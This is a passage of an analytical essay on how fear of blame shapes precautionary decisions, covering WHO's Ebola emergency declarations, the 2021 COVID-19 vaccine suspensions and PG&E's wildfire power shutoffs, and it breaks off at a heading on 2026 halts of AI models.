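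The messages best support the explanation that WHO did not want to harm or offend the affected countries. Guinea's health ministry passed on only confirmed cases, which Pierre Formenty, one of WHO's leading Ebola experts, believed was meant to reassure foreigners working in mining. Briand later compared an emergency declaration to signing a developing country's death warrant. WHO denied that politics had played a role and said people had misinterpreted the documents, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. The 10 June memo is hard to reconcile with that denial.

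Some of this caution was concern about real harm, not fear of blame. More than 40 countries did impose restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice, which hurt the affected economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. In the model, such restrictions raise C, the harm caused by the alarm itself, so a careful official should require somewhat stronger evidence before declaring an emergency. The worry about a "hostile act" is closer to blame avoidance, because WHO answers to its member governments. But the blame would have come from West African governments, not from the European critics of 2010.

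The swine flu episode may also have indirectly delayed the response to Ebola. Fineberg's committee had proposed a $100 million crisis fund and an emergency health workforce, and governments created neither before the outbreak. The panel thought that carrying out the 2011 recommendations would have left the world far better prepared. The mild pandemic may have made such spending seem less urgent, as narrow escapes did in the experiments on near misses. The 2008 financial crisis had also left governments with less money, and there is no evidence to separate its effect from that of the mild pandemic.

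The criticism in 2010 of the WHO's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic probably made officials somewhat more hesitant to declare an emergency over Ebola, but they had enough other reasons to wait that they might have declared it just as late anyway. Nobody can test this, because there is only one WHO and the two diseases are very different.

### A middle step between silence and a full alarm

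The panel also blamed the lack of any warning level between an ordinary outbreak and a full emergency. It suggested an intermediate alert that would bring in other countries earlier, and WHO referred the idea to a review committee. But when member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they rejected a similar proposal for an "early action alert" and instead added a level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause disruption, and requires coordinated action. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States and ten others had rejected them.

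The old emergency is now the middle step, but officials who are unsure whether to declare one still have nothing milder to choose. A lower step might help them, though it could also delay the full alarm. Suppose, as in the AI company example, that a full alarm brings 1 unit of blame and a disaster after silence brings 5, which puts the blame threshold at 20%. Now add a milder alert that brings 0.3 units of blame and prevents 60% of disasters. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected blame is:

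Silence: 5p

Milder alert: 0.3 + 0.4 × 5p = 0.3 + 2p

Full alarm: 1

An official who cares only about blame now issues the milder alert when p is between 10% and 35%, and raises the full alarm only above 35%. Some action therefore comes earlier. But between 20% and 35%, the official would previously have raised the full alarm and now issues an alert that fails to prevent 40% of disasters. Whether the extra step reduces harm overall depends on how many outbreaks fall into each range.

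A milder alert also reduces the harm only if other governments respond to it more calmly. To change their responses directly, the panel asked for penalties against countries that imposed unjustified restrictions. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objected that WHO and the affected countries had failed to meet their own obligations first, and that governments were unlikely to agree to penalties.

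On 17 May 2026, WHO's current director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the first emergency under the amended rules, over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The day before, Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026). WHO (2026) noted that Tedros was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee.

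The new top level may not explain this speed. After the West African epidemic, critics had attacked WHO for acting too slowly, and Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) connects the quick declaration with lessons from COVID-19. If blame for overreacting can slow an institution, blame for delay may speed it up, but the evidence for this is no stronger than the evidence about 2014.

Tedros also said that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency and rated the global risk as low. Within days, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. Declaring a pandemic emergency, the highest alert level, might have provoked more bans, but the affected countries faced restrictions even under the lower one. In August, with more than 5,000 confirmed cases, WHO still did not class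 the epidemic as a pandemic emergency, according to its *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The quick declaration did not contain the disease either. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Tedros said in August that the epidemic had a "big head start" (Xinhua, *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge*, 2026). The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, there was no approved vaccine against this species of Ebola, and fighting had driven more than 100,000 people from their homes. Thousands of community health workers had also lost their jobs because of American aid cuts, according to Völkerrechtsblog. These problems give reason to doubt that an earlier declaration in 2014 would by itself have prevented most of the later deaths, although more people might have died in 2026 if Tedros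 had waited as long as Chan did.

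## The COVID-19 vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021, most European Union governments stopped using a COVID-19 vaccine within a week of the first national suspension, against the advice of their shared regulator. A month later, the United States paused a different vaccine. Officials acted quickly both times, whereas WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. In some countries, fear of blame seems to have pushed officials towards halting vaccination. The halts could lead to deaths, because people who missed a dose could catch the disease.

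### What officials stopped, and for how long

Austria stopped using one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine in early March after a recipient developed blood clots and died, according to Horowitz and Mueller (2021) in *Europe's Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*. By 11 March, Denmark, Norway and Iceland had suspended the vaccine altogether. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, advised governments to keep using it. The agency knew of 30 clotting cases among about 5 million recipients, no more than it would expect among unvaccinated people. France's health minister, Olivier Véran, also saw no reason to stop, Medical Xpress reported that day in *France sees 'no need' to suspend AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021).

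Germany suspended the vaccine on 15 March. Its vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, had found nothing unusual three days earlier, but new reports then brought the total to seven people with severe clots in the veins of the brain and too few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Three had died. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021) explains that about one such case would be normal among the 1.6 million people vaccinated. The probability of seven or more occurring by chance would then be about 1 in 12,000. Regulators watch for many side effects at once, so the chance of a coincidence in at least one of them is higher, but this was still strong evidence of danger. The patients were between about 20 and 50 years old, an age range in which COVID-19 seldom kills.

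Italy, France and Spain quickly followed, and 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Italy was recording more than 300 COVID-19 deaths a day at the time. On 18 March, the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, though a link with rare clots was possible. The agency had reviewed 25 cases of two rare clotting disorders among around 20 million recipients in Britain and the European Economic Area, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). Germany and Italy resumed using the vaccine on 19 March.

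The American pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine began on 13 April, when COVID-19 was killing about 700 Americans a day. After more than 6.8 million doses, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed both clots and low platelets. In announcing the pause, the federal public health and medicines agencies, CDC and FDA (2021), pointed out that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. The pause gave the agencies time to warn doctors.

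Ten days later, an expert committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a new warning. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors had confirmed 15 cases by then and that three of the patients had died. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for women under 50.

Neither vaccine returned to full use after the suspensions. France restarted AstraZeneca vaccinations only for people over 55, and on 1 April Germany's vaccine committee advised using it mainly for people aged 60 and over. Denmark and Norway never resumed using it. In December 2021, the American committee recommended other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's, and in May 2022 the FDA limited it to adults who could not or would not take another.

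### Clotting deaths avoided and COVID-19 deaths caused

The suspicion about clots was right, but a halt that responds to a real danger can still do more harm than good. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, from late March 2021, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues estimated how many extra deaths would result from pausing AstraZeneca vaccinations in Italy and France. They simulated an epidemic in which each country gave 100,000 doses a day of a vaccine that was 59% effective, then paused for various lengths of time. In the simulation, a three-day pause led to about 260 extra COVID-19 deaths in Italy and 130 in France over the following 500 days.

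For the vaccine's own risk, they took a worst case of six clotting cases per million doses, all fatal. The number of deaths avoided by pausing for three days is then:

3 × 100,000 × 6 / 1,000,000 = 1.8

In Italy, the pause would therefore cause about 140 times as many deaths as it avoided, and in France about 70 times as many. Faranda and colleagues also estimate roughly 300 clotting deaths over 500 days of vaccination, but that figure is not comparable with a three-day pause.

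The results for COVID-19 deaths depend heavily on a few assumptions. The first two rows below come from the model, and the others are simple adjustments to it.

| Assumption | Extra COVID-19 deaths in Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths in France |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination resumes at the old rate | 260 | 130 |
| Vaccination resumes at double the rate for three days | about 130 | about 65 |
| Old rate, but 1% of infections are fatal instead of 4% | about 64 | about 32 |
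| Double rate and 1% fatality | about 32 | about 16 |
| Other vaccines replace every missed dose at once | about 0 | about 0 |

The model has about 4% of infected people dying because it assumes that 1.5% of them die each day and that people stay infected for about 2.7 days on average. Most estimates at the time were closer to 1% or below. However, the adjustment keeps the number of infections the same, and if the model started with too few, correcting that would raise the death estimate again. The French results are also uneven, rising only from 130 deaths for a three-day pause to 160 for a seven-day one, so the three-day figure is very rough.

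The effect of a suspension depends most on replacement doses. In *Aussetzung der Impfung mit dem COVID-19-Impfstoff AstraZeneca* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), a written answer to parliament, the German government said that daily vaccinations did not fall significantly from 16 to 18 March because clinics gave more of the other vaccines. It thought nobody could calculate the effect of so short a pause on deaths. But vaccine was scarce, and using next week's doses early only delays the shortage. Italy expected to lose 200,000 vaccinations and make them up quickly, partly with Pfizer's vaccine.

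As a rough check, MacNeil and colleagues estimated that six more months of Johnson & Johnson vaccinations in the United States, or 9.8 million doses, would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths and cause about 26 clotting cases. That is 60 to 146 deaths prevented per million doses, or 18 to 44 for the 300,000 doses missed in the Italian simulation. Italy's epidemic was worse, so its true figure was probably higher. Even 18 deaths is ten times the number of clotting deaths avoided. Unless other vaccines replaced nearly all the missed doses, suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine for everyone probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

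The balance of benefit and risk differed greatly between older and younger women. According to MacNeil and colleagues, a million doses given to women aged 50 or over would be expected to prevent 394 COVID-19 deaths in the month after the pause and cause one clotting case. For women aged 18 to 49, a million doses would prevent six deaths and cause seven clotting cases. If a fifth of those cases were fatal, as was true of the first 15, the vaccine would kill one or two of these women for every six it saved.

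German officials knew on 15 March that all seven patients were about 50 or younger. They could have halted the vaccine for younger people and kept giving it to older ones, which would have avoided most of the clots with much less harm than a full halt. There would still have been some harm, because younger people also spread the virus. In the American model, limiting the vaccine to people over 50 prevented only 54 to 257 deaths in six months. Giving it to younger adults as well prevented at least 500 more deaths but caused 24 more clotting cases. The harm from an age limit again depends largely on how many younger people would have taken another vaccine instead.

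### Why other governments followed Germany

Reuters reported that Jens Spahn, the German health minister, called the suspension "a purely technical and not a political decision". The timing supports his claim, since the regulator changed its advice when the number of cases changed.

Other governments had less evidence of their own. The French medicines agency, ANSM, reported in *Suspension temporaire par mesure de précaution de l'utilisation du vaccin AstraZeneca* (2021) that France had few reported cases and no deaths. Italy's agency, AIFA, wrote in its *precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) that it was acting in line with other European countries. Reuters reported that AIFA's director general, Nicola Magrini, had told a newspaper that the choice was political and that the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks. The Luxembourg government (2021) said it had decided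 to align with countries such as France and Germany.

An Italian official told Horowitz and Mueller that Roberto Speranza, the health minister, had warned Prime Minister Mario Draghi that public pressure would be unbearable if Italy alone used a vaccine that the rest of Europe considered too dangerous. This is the best evidence that blame mattered, but it is a second-hand account from an unnamed source, and Draghi also wanted European countries to act together. Following Germany could even have been sensible if German doctors had spotted something others had missed, especially with the EMA's verdict only three days away.

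In the model, Germany's decision would lower A, the blame an Italian minister would face for halting, because the minister could cite Germany's example. It would also raise B, because if someone later died from a clot, the minister would seem to have ignored a warning. If A fell from 1 to 0.1 and B rose from 5 to 20, the blame threshold would drop from 20% to 0.5%. A commentator in The New European argued that a bad decision made with others is politically safer than a good one made alone. The same pressure can delay a halt while nobody else has halted. Four days before France suspended the vaccine, Véran had cited the EMA's advice as a reason to continue.

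Halting did not fully protect ministers from blame. Within hours, Karl Lauterbach, the health expert of Spahn's coalition partner, called the German suspension a "big mistake", and a state health minister called it a "disaster".

### Victims with names

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted identifiable victims, who are particular, known people, with statistical victims, who are unknown members of a group whose size people can only estimate. He observed that people give readily to save a known child but resist a small tax that would prevent deaths among strangers.

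The suspected victims of the vaccine were identifiable. ANSA (2021), the Italian news agency, reported the deaths of a sailor, two police officers, a teacher and a school janitor, and named a woman from Naples who was critically ill. AIFA stressed that nobody had shown the vaccine was responsible. Faranda and colleagues mention that Italian authorities were investigating health workers for manslaughter because people they had vaccinated later died. If the pause caused 64 extra COVID-19 deaths in Italy, those deaths would have been scattered over many months among thousands of others. Doctors would have recorded the virus as the cause, and no family could have shown that their relative died because of a missed dose.

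Whether a victim has a name may matter less than whether someone can be held responsible. Most experiments on identifiable victims measure donations to charity, and the effect is small, with an average correlation of 0.05 in a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known experiment in 2023, they found no effect. These studies did not ask people to blame anyone, so they are weak evidence of how the public would judge a health minister. A clotting death also followed an injection that officials had recommended, and in the laboratory vaccination problems people were especially reluctant to cause harm directly.

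Omission bias can favour halting a vaccine but count against halting an AI service, partly because giving each injection is a separate act. Continuing is the default in both cases, but a minister who suspends a vaccination campaign can feel that they have stopped doing something dangerous, whereas for the head of an AI company, halting the service is itself the act.

### Whether a visible pause protects trust

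Germany's health ministry defended the suspension by saying that vaccination depends on trust and that people must be sure officials are holding nothing back, according to *Impfstopp*, a report on the German pharmacy news site PTA IN LOVE. Lauterbach, by contrast, predicted that suspending an urgently needed vaccine would undermine trust.

*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspension, but most of the increase soon disappeared. A YouGov poll in mid-March found that more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought the vaccine unsafe than safe.

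There is less evidence that the pauses reduced vaccination. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that did not, allowing for vaccine supply and for lasting differences between countries. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). However, that p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a substantial drop. People in countries that did not pause also read the news from Germany, which would make the two groups look more alike.

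Surveys also found no clear overall drop in willingness to be vaccinated after the suspensions. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, collected 2,628 responses from Dutch people shortly before the suspension and after it ended, and reported no significant changes. In the United States, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* found that the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was already rising before the Johnson & Johnson pause and levelled off afterwards. The pause made some people less willing to be vaccinated, but they tended to be less willing to take any of the vaccines.

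The critics therefore seem to have exaggerated the damage. It is harder to show that pausing protected trust, because that depends on what people would have thought if officials had carried on and the link with clots had emerged later. Britain, which kept using the vaccine, is the closest thing to a test. By 31 March its regulator had received 79 reports of clots with low platelets from about 20 million doses. It later offered younger adults other vaccines, and nearly nine in ten adults had received a first dose by August. Trust could evidently survive without a pause too, at least when the regulator published its figures.

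### Blame in drug regulation

Critics have long argued that fear of blame makes regulators too slow to approve medicines. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no congressional inquiry into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too many to count. Tabarrok made a similar complaint about the FDA during the pandemic, and the accountable subjects in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment behaved much as these critics would expect.

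But regulators have sometimes earned praise for withholding approval. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. She got credit because other countries had sold the drug and thousands of babies there had been born with severe deformities, so Americans could see what she had prevented. The preparedness paradox is much weaker when people can see what happened in a country that didn't take the precaution.

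Delay can also bring blame when the people waiting for a drug are organised and visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. The agency sped up some of its procedures, and in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied FDA reviews of 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000, and found that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease got more media coverage or had a wealthier patient group.

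Whether regulators are too cautious overall depends on the disease. In 2019, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what limit on the risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimize harm to patients. The usual limit in their analysis is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they estimated that the best limit was over 20%, so the usual standard would reject too many useful drugs. For prostate cancer, the best limit was between 1% and 2%, so the usual standard is slightly too lenient.

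Timidity among regulators does not explain the European suspensions very well. The EMA advised governments throughout to keep using the vaccine, and the head of Italy's agency defended it even as his government suspended it. On 11 March, France's agency had advised Véran against a suspension. In Italy and France, the pressure to halt seems to have come mainly from politicians, who had to answer to voters within days for a death. The EMA may have had its own reason to defend the vaccine, since it had recommended approval less than two months earlier and a reversal could have looked like an admission of error.

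## Power shutoffs against wildfire in California

Cutting off electricity before a windstorm resembles switching off an AI service more closely than suspending a vaccine does, because the service is already running and customers notice at once when it stops. A shutoff also leaves better evidence than most precautions, because crews inspect the lines before restoring power and sometimes find a tree lying across wires that would have been live. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, called off a planned shutoff in November 2018, on the day its equipment started the deadliest wildfire in the state's history. Eleven months later, it cut power to more than 700,000 customers in a single shutoff.

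### How a utility decides to cut power

Wind can push bare power lines together or drop a branch across them, making electricity arc through the air and throw off sparks. In dry grass and a strong wind, one spark can start a fire that spreads faster than firefighters can contain it. In 2017, PG&E's lines ignited fires in at least 16 places in northern California, according to KQED.

San Diego's utility, whose lines had started catastrophic fires in 2003 and 2007, began precautionary shutoffs in 2013. PG&E did not try one until October 2018. By then the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, had confirmed in *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018) that these utilities could cut power to protect public safety, and had set rules for warning customers.

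PG&E described its 2018 procedure in a 2019 safety plan. Its meteorologists forecast wind, humidity and the dryness of vegetation. If the forecast looked dangerous enough, the company opened an emergency centre, where an "Officer in Charge" decided whether to cut power. The officer looked for an official fire weather warning, humidity of about 20% or less, sustained winds above about 25 miles per hour and gusts above about 45. The officer also considered reports from crews in the field. No formula combined these factors, so the officer had to use judgement.

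Leaving the power on was still the default, but a utility that prepared for a shutoff and then decided against it also had to send the regulator a report explaining why, as Carrier Management (2018) noted.

### The cancelled shutoff of November 2018

PG&E's first shutoff, on 14 October 2018, affected about 60,000 customers. Afterwards 146 of them claimed compensation, mostly for spoiled food, and the company refused to pay, according to Greentech Media's *Why PG&E Didn’t Cut the Power to Possibly Prevent California’s Deadliest Wildfire*.

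Three weeks later, on 6 November, PG&E warned about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power. The next day it reduced the number to 63,000 and judged that the weather was close to its shutoff criteria but did not meet them. At about 6:15 a.m. on 8 November, the high-voltage Caribou-Palermo line failed, according to PG&E's incident report to the regulator (PG&E (2018)). Someone at a nearby PG&E dam reported a fire about 15 minutes later. That afternoon, PG&E announced that the weather did not warrant a shutoff and thanked customers for preparing for one (YubaNet (2018)). The Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed 18,804 buildings, including most of the town of Paradise, according to UPI (2019).

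Michael Wara, an energy policy expert at Stanford University, argued that conditions seemed to have passed PG&E's own threshold for a shutoff. A weather station near Paradise had recorded gusts of 52 miles per hour hours before the fire. "Not meeting the shutoff criteria is not evidence of safety," he wrote. He told Claims Journal (2018) that the threshold should be lower than the level at which danger begins. A lower threshold would leave a margin for bad forecasts but would also cause more needless shutoffs.

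But the planned shutoff would not have covered the line that started the fire. In 2018, PG&E's programme covered the distribution lines that serve streets and homes, but long-distance transmission lines only up to 70 kilovolts. The Caribou-Palermo line carried 115 kilovolts. If PG&E had gone ahead, the line would have stayed on, and the fire would probably have started anyway. A smaller line nearby also malfunctioned that morning, and state investigators found that it had started a second fire, which the first soon overran.

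The earlier decision about which lines to include was therefore the one that mattered. The regulator let utilities switch off any line they thought necessary. San Diego's utility shut down transmission lines in windstorms, while PG&E and Southern California Edison did not. PG&E had a reason for caution, since cutting a transmission line can black out places far from any fire danger (Insurance Journal, 2019). Such blackouts raise both C, the harm done by the halt itself, and the blame for it. According to BTW Media, the local district attorney found no evidence that leaving out 115-kilovolt lines was reckless, but concluded that the Caribou-Palermo line would have qualified for a shutoff that day if PG&E had included them.

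Proper inspection, a cheaper precaution, would also have worked. According to KPBS, the line failed because a hook on an old tower had worn through after decades in the wind, and investigators thought proper inspections would have revealed the wear. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter (ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had ‘severe wear’*). Although the Camp Fire is good evidence of neglected maintenance, it only weakly supports the claim that fear of blame made an official cancel a shutoff that would have saved Paradise.

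### The shutoffs of October 2019

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing billions of dollars in claims from the fires. The next month it published a new safety plan that made all transmission lines in areas of high fire danger eligible for shutoff. The programme grew from about 370 miles of transmission line to 5,500, and from about 7,000 miles of distribution line to 25,200.

On 9 October, PG&E began cutting power to 732,348 customers in 35 counties. A customer is a home or business with its own account, so the number of people affected was much larger. A second shutoff on 23 October affected about 177,000 customers, and two more between 26 and 31 October together affected about 941,000. The average outage in these last two shutoffs lasted about 55 hours.

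Using a calculator designed for shorter outages, Wara estimated that the 9 October shutoff could cost the economy as much as $2.5 billion. The harm to people who needed electricity for medical reasons is harder to measure. Robert Mardis, a 67-year-old who relied on oxygen equipment, died minutes after the power went off at his home, but the coroner attributed his death to heart disease. Deaths among people who are already ill are hard to link to an outage, so a shutoff, like a missed vaccine dose, can have victims who can't be identified individually.

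People were angry, partly because PG&E handled the shutoffs badly. Its website failed under the traffic, and about 50,000 customers did not get proper warning, according to KPBS. Governor Gavin Newsom blamed the blackouts on years of corporate greed and mismanagement, and someone shot at a PG&E truck on a motorway. The company's chief executive said shutoffs might be necessary for another ten years.

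Wara's estimate makes it possible to work out a rough harm threshold. The insurer Munich Re put the Camp Fire's total losses at $16.5 billion. If the 9 October shutoff cost $2.5 billion, it was worth carrying out when the chance of preventing a fire that costly was above 15%:

2.5 / 16.5 ≈ 15%

The cancelled shutoff of November 2018 would have affected only 63,000 customers. At the same cost per customer, it would have cost about $215 million, giving a harm threshold of about 1.3%. A shutoff that small could be worthwhile on a fairly weak warning if it covered the dangerous lines. Both thresholds leave out deaths from fires and outages, and $2.5 billion was the top of Wara's range, so the true thresholds may be lower.

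### What crews found on the lines

Crews inspected nearly 25,000 miles of distribution line and 2,500 miles of transmission line after the 9 October shutoff, according to T&D World. They found 193 cases of damage, and PG&E judged that 116 of them could have caused arcing. In November, PG&E released photographs of these 116 in its *Final Update for 10/9 PSPS Event* (2019), under a headline announcing that potential wildfires had been averted. In the text, PG&E wrote only that the damage could possibly have started fires. PG&E had a strong reason to publicise the damage, because the regulator had just ordered it to explain why it should not face penalties for its handling of the shutoffs.

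The regulator also hired Technosylva, which makes software that predicts how fires spread, to estimate what the damage might have led to. For each case, analysts simulated a fire that started at the damaged spot and burned for 24 hours in the winds forecast for that day, then counted the people and buildings in its path. The figures below come from Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021), on the first shutoff, and its *PSPS 2019 Event Wildfire Risk Analysis*, on the two in late October.

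| | 9–12 October | Late October |
|---|---|---|
| Customers without power | 732,348 | about 941,000 |
| Cases of damage | 193 | 441 |
| Simulated fires | 114 | 422 |
| People in the fires' paths | 36,015 | 421,271 |
| Buildings in the fires' paths | 18,819 | 257,570 |

These totals are much too high to be estimates of what the shutoffs prevented. PG&E alone decided which damage would have caused arcing, and the analysts assumed that every arc would start a fire and that nobody would fight the fires. In some cases they moved the start of a fire to the worst weather within 12 hours. They counted some buildings several times because the simulated fires overlapped. The late October figure is nearly 14 times the number of buildings the Camp Fire destroyed. The regulator's staff released the analysis of the first shutoff without checking its findings.

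Inspections after a shutoff are also likely to err in the other direction, by missing fires that might have started when wires swung together in the wind. Such contact can throw off sparks without leaving damage that a crew would notice.

The counts are still useful, because they remain informative even if very few arcs would have started fires. Suppose that each of the 114 damaged spots had only a 1% chance of starting a fire, independently of the others. The chance of at least one fire would be:

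1 − 0.99¹¹⁴ ≈ 68%

A serious fire would have been much less likely. Of the 114 simulated fires, 20 accounted for 67% of the people affected. If each had a 1% chance of starting, the chance that at least one of those 20 would have started is about 18%. At 5% each, it is about 64%. Given the damage, the shutoff probably prevented some fire, but it is uncertain whether it prevented a disaster.

The simulated fires of 9–12 October reached slightly more buildings than the Camp Fire destroyed. Assuming a similar cost per building, the $2.5 billion shutoff would have been worthwhile if it prevented the destruction of about 15% of the buildings reached. For late October, the same arithmetic gives a little over 1%. Overlapping fires and longer outages make that figure too low, but the gap is large enough that the late October shutoffs are much easier to defend. Technosylva also called them reasonable.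 For the first shutoff, it noted that 54 of the 114 fires would have affected fewer than 100 people each, so cutting power to some of those areas may not have been worthwhile. Like the Year 2000 repairs, that shutoff was probably needed but larger than it should have been.

### Penalties for the fires and for the shutoffs

The CPUC penalised PG&E $2.137 billion for the 2017 and 2018 fires, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. Much of this was safety spending that PG&E could not recover from its customers. It also included a $200 million fine that the CPUC permanently suspended, partly to protect the money available for victims, according to YubaNet. The penalty for the autumn 2019 shutoffs was $106 million. PG&E had to pay only $20 million more, because the CPUC subtracted $86 million that shareholders had already credited to customers at the governor's direction.

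The fire penalty was therefore about 20 times as large as the shutoff penalty. The fire penalty was for PG&E's part in causing the fires, and the shutoff penalty was for failing to follow the rules for shutoffs, such as warning customers properly. A company that followed those rules might have paid nothing for cutting power, so the ratio doesn't show how much worse the regulator considered leaving the power on than cutting it.

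The Kincade Fire is a closer comparison because it started in the same month as the shutoffs. On 23 October 2019, PG&E had cut power to distribution lines in part of Sonoma County but left a transmission line running, and a broken cable on that line started the fire. It destroyed 374 buildings but killed nobody. PG&E accepted $125 million in penalties and unrecoverable costs for the fire, according to the CPUC. This was more than the company's penalties for all of that autumn's shutoffs.

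Compensation rules greatly widened the gap between what a utility risked by causing a fire and what it risked by shutting off power. California courts can hold a utility responsible for property damage caused by its equipment even if it was not negligent. PG&E agreed to pay about $25.5 billion, partly in shares, to settle claims over the 2017 and 2018 fires and an earlier one. People who lost income or food in a shutoff had no similar right to compensation.

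Money is only a rough measure of blame, but it shows that PG&E was under pressure to cut power. If PG&E expected to pay $106 million for a badly handled shutoff and $16.5 billion for another Camp Fire, its blame threshold was about 0.6%, far below the harm threshold of 15% for a shutoff the size of the one on 9 October. Even if it expected to pay only half the cost of a fire, the blame threshold would be 1.3%. A company in that position has reason to cut power too often, because it pays for most of the damage from a fire while its customers bear most of the cost of an outage.

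### How long the reversal lasted

By 2019, cutting power was the better way to avoid blame, a change that no single disaster caused. Before the Camp Fire, PG&E had already written in its report on the October 2018 shutoff that recent wildfires and the regulator's new resolution had changed its view of when to cut power. The Camp Fire and the bankruptcy then led PG&E to widen the programme greatly. PG&E had also learned that its transmission lines could start a catastrophic fire, which would have been a good reason to include them in shutoffs even if nobody had blamed the company.

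Later shutoffs were often much smaller. In its 2020 plan, PG&E proposed installing 592 devices that could isolate small sections of the network (Daily Energy Insider's *PG&E releases 2020 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*). A shutoff in August 2023 affected only 3,900 customers, and almost 90% of them regained power the same day (PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS* (2023)). Public anger may have encouraged the smaller shutoffs, but better equipment also helped, and the weather differed each year. PG&E was still preparing shutoffs in November 2024, and it called them a last resort that year, as it had in 2018, though the programme had changed greatly in between.

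The reversal was slower to reach other companies. In June 2023, an Oregon jury found the utility PacifiCorp grossly negligent over fires in a 2020 windstorm, when it had left its lines on. The company appealed. Two months later, fire destroyed much of Lahaina, in Hawaii, and killed 102 people. Hawaiian Electric still had no programme of precautionary shutoffs, nearly five years after the Camp Fire. Its chief executive said afterwards that shutoffs were controversial and that Lahaina needed electricity to pump water for firefighters. The need to pump water was a real reason to keep the power on, beyond any fear of blame.

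Maui's fire department and federal investigators concluded that the fire began when broken lines became live again in the morning. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it flared up in the afternoon wind. A shutoff before dawn, with an inspection before the power came back, would therefore probably have prevented it. In 2024, Hawaiian Electric and other defendants agreed to pay about $4 billion in compensation, and the company started a shutoff programme. San Diego's utility and PG&E had also started shutoffs only after catastrophic fires on their own networks, even though PG&E had had San Diego's example for five years.

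The Eaton Fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses in January 2025. After an 18-month investigation, county fire officials concluded in August 2026 that arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower had started it, CBS News reported in *California's Eaton Fire in Altadena sparked by SoCal Edison electric tower*. Edison had earlier suggested that live lines running alongside could have sent current into the idle one. If so, a shutoff would have had to include the live lines to prevent the fire. Edison had left them on because it judged that the wind was below its threshold for transmission lines.

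The settlement over the Kincade Fire was an earlier warning about unused equipment. It required PG&E's shareholders to pay $85 million towards removing abandoned transmission lines, but it did not bind Edison. In the Camp, Kincade and Eaton fires, the utility's shutoff did not cover the equipment at fault. Companies trying to avoid a repeat of the last disaster may watch the equipment that caused it and overlook other dangers.

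Edison now faces hundreds of lawsuits over the 2025 Eaton fire, as well as a federal one seeking more than $40 million (Taxin and Weber, 2026, *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*). The company accepts that its equipment was probably involved, but argues that starting a fire is different from spreading it. It has brought claims against other agencies over the emergency response and the surrounding vegetation. Edison also has some financial protection that PG&E lacked in 2018. In July 2019, California created a $21 billion fund to help utilities pay wildfire claims, and limited what shareholders must repay if a company has acted prudently. The fund reduces the risk that one fire will bankrupt a utility, but it also lowers B, the blame for a disaster after leaving the power on. This weakens one of the pressures that made PG&E so ready to cut power in 2019.

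## The halts of advanced AI models in 2026

After a power shutoff, a branch lying across a line gives some idea of what would have happened with the current on. A halted AI model can provide better evidence, because its maker can still run it in a closed test. Three halts in 2026 involved models that could be tested this way, though outsiders saw little of the evidence. In June, a US government order led Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to withdraw two of its most capable models. In August, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that it had paused some training, and in September it cancelled the launch of a new model.

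### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

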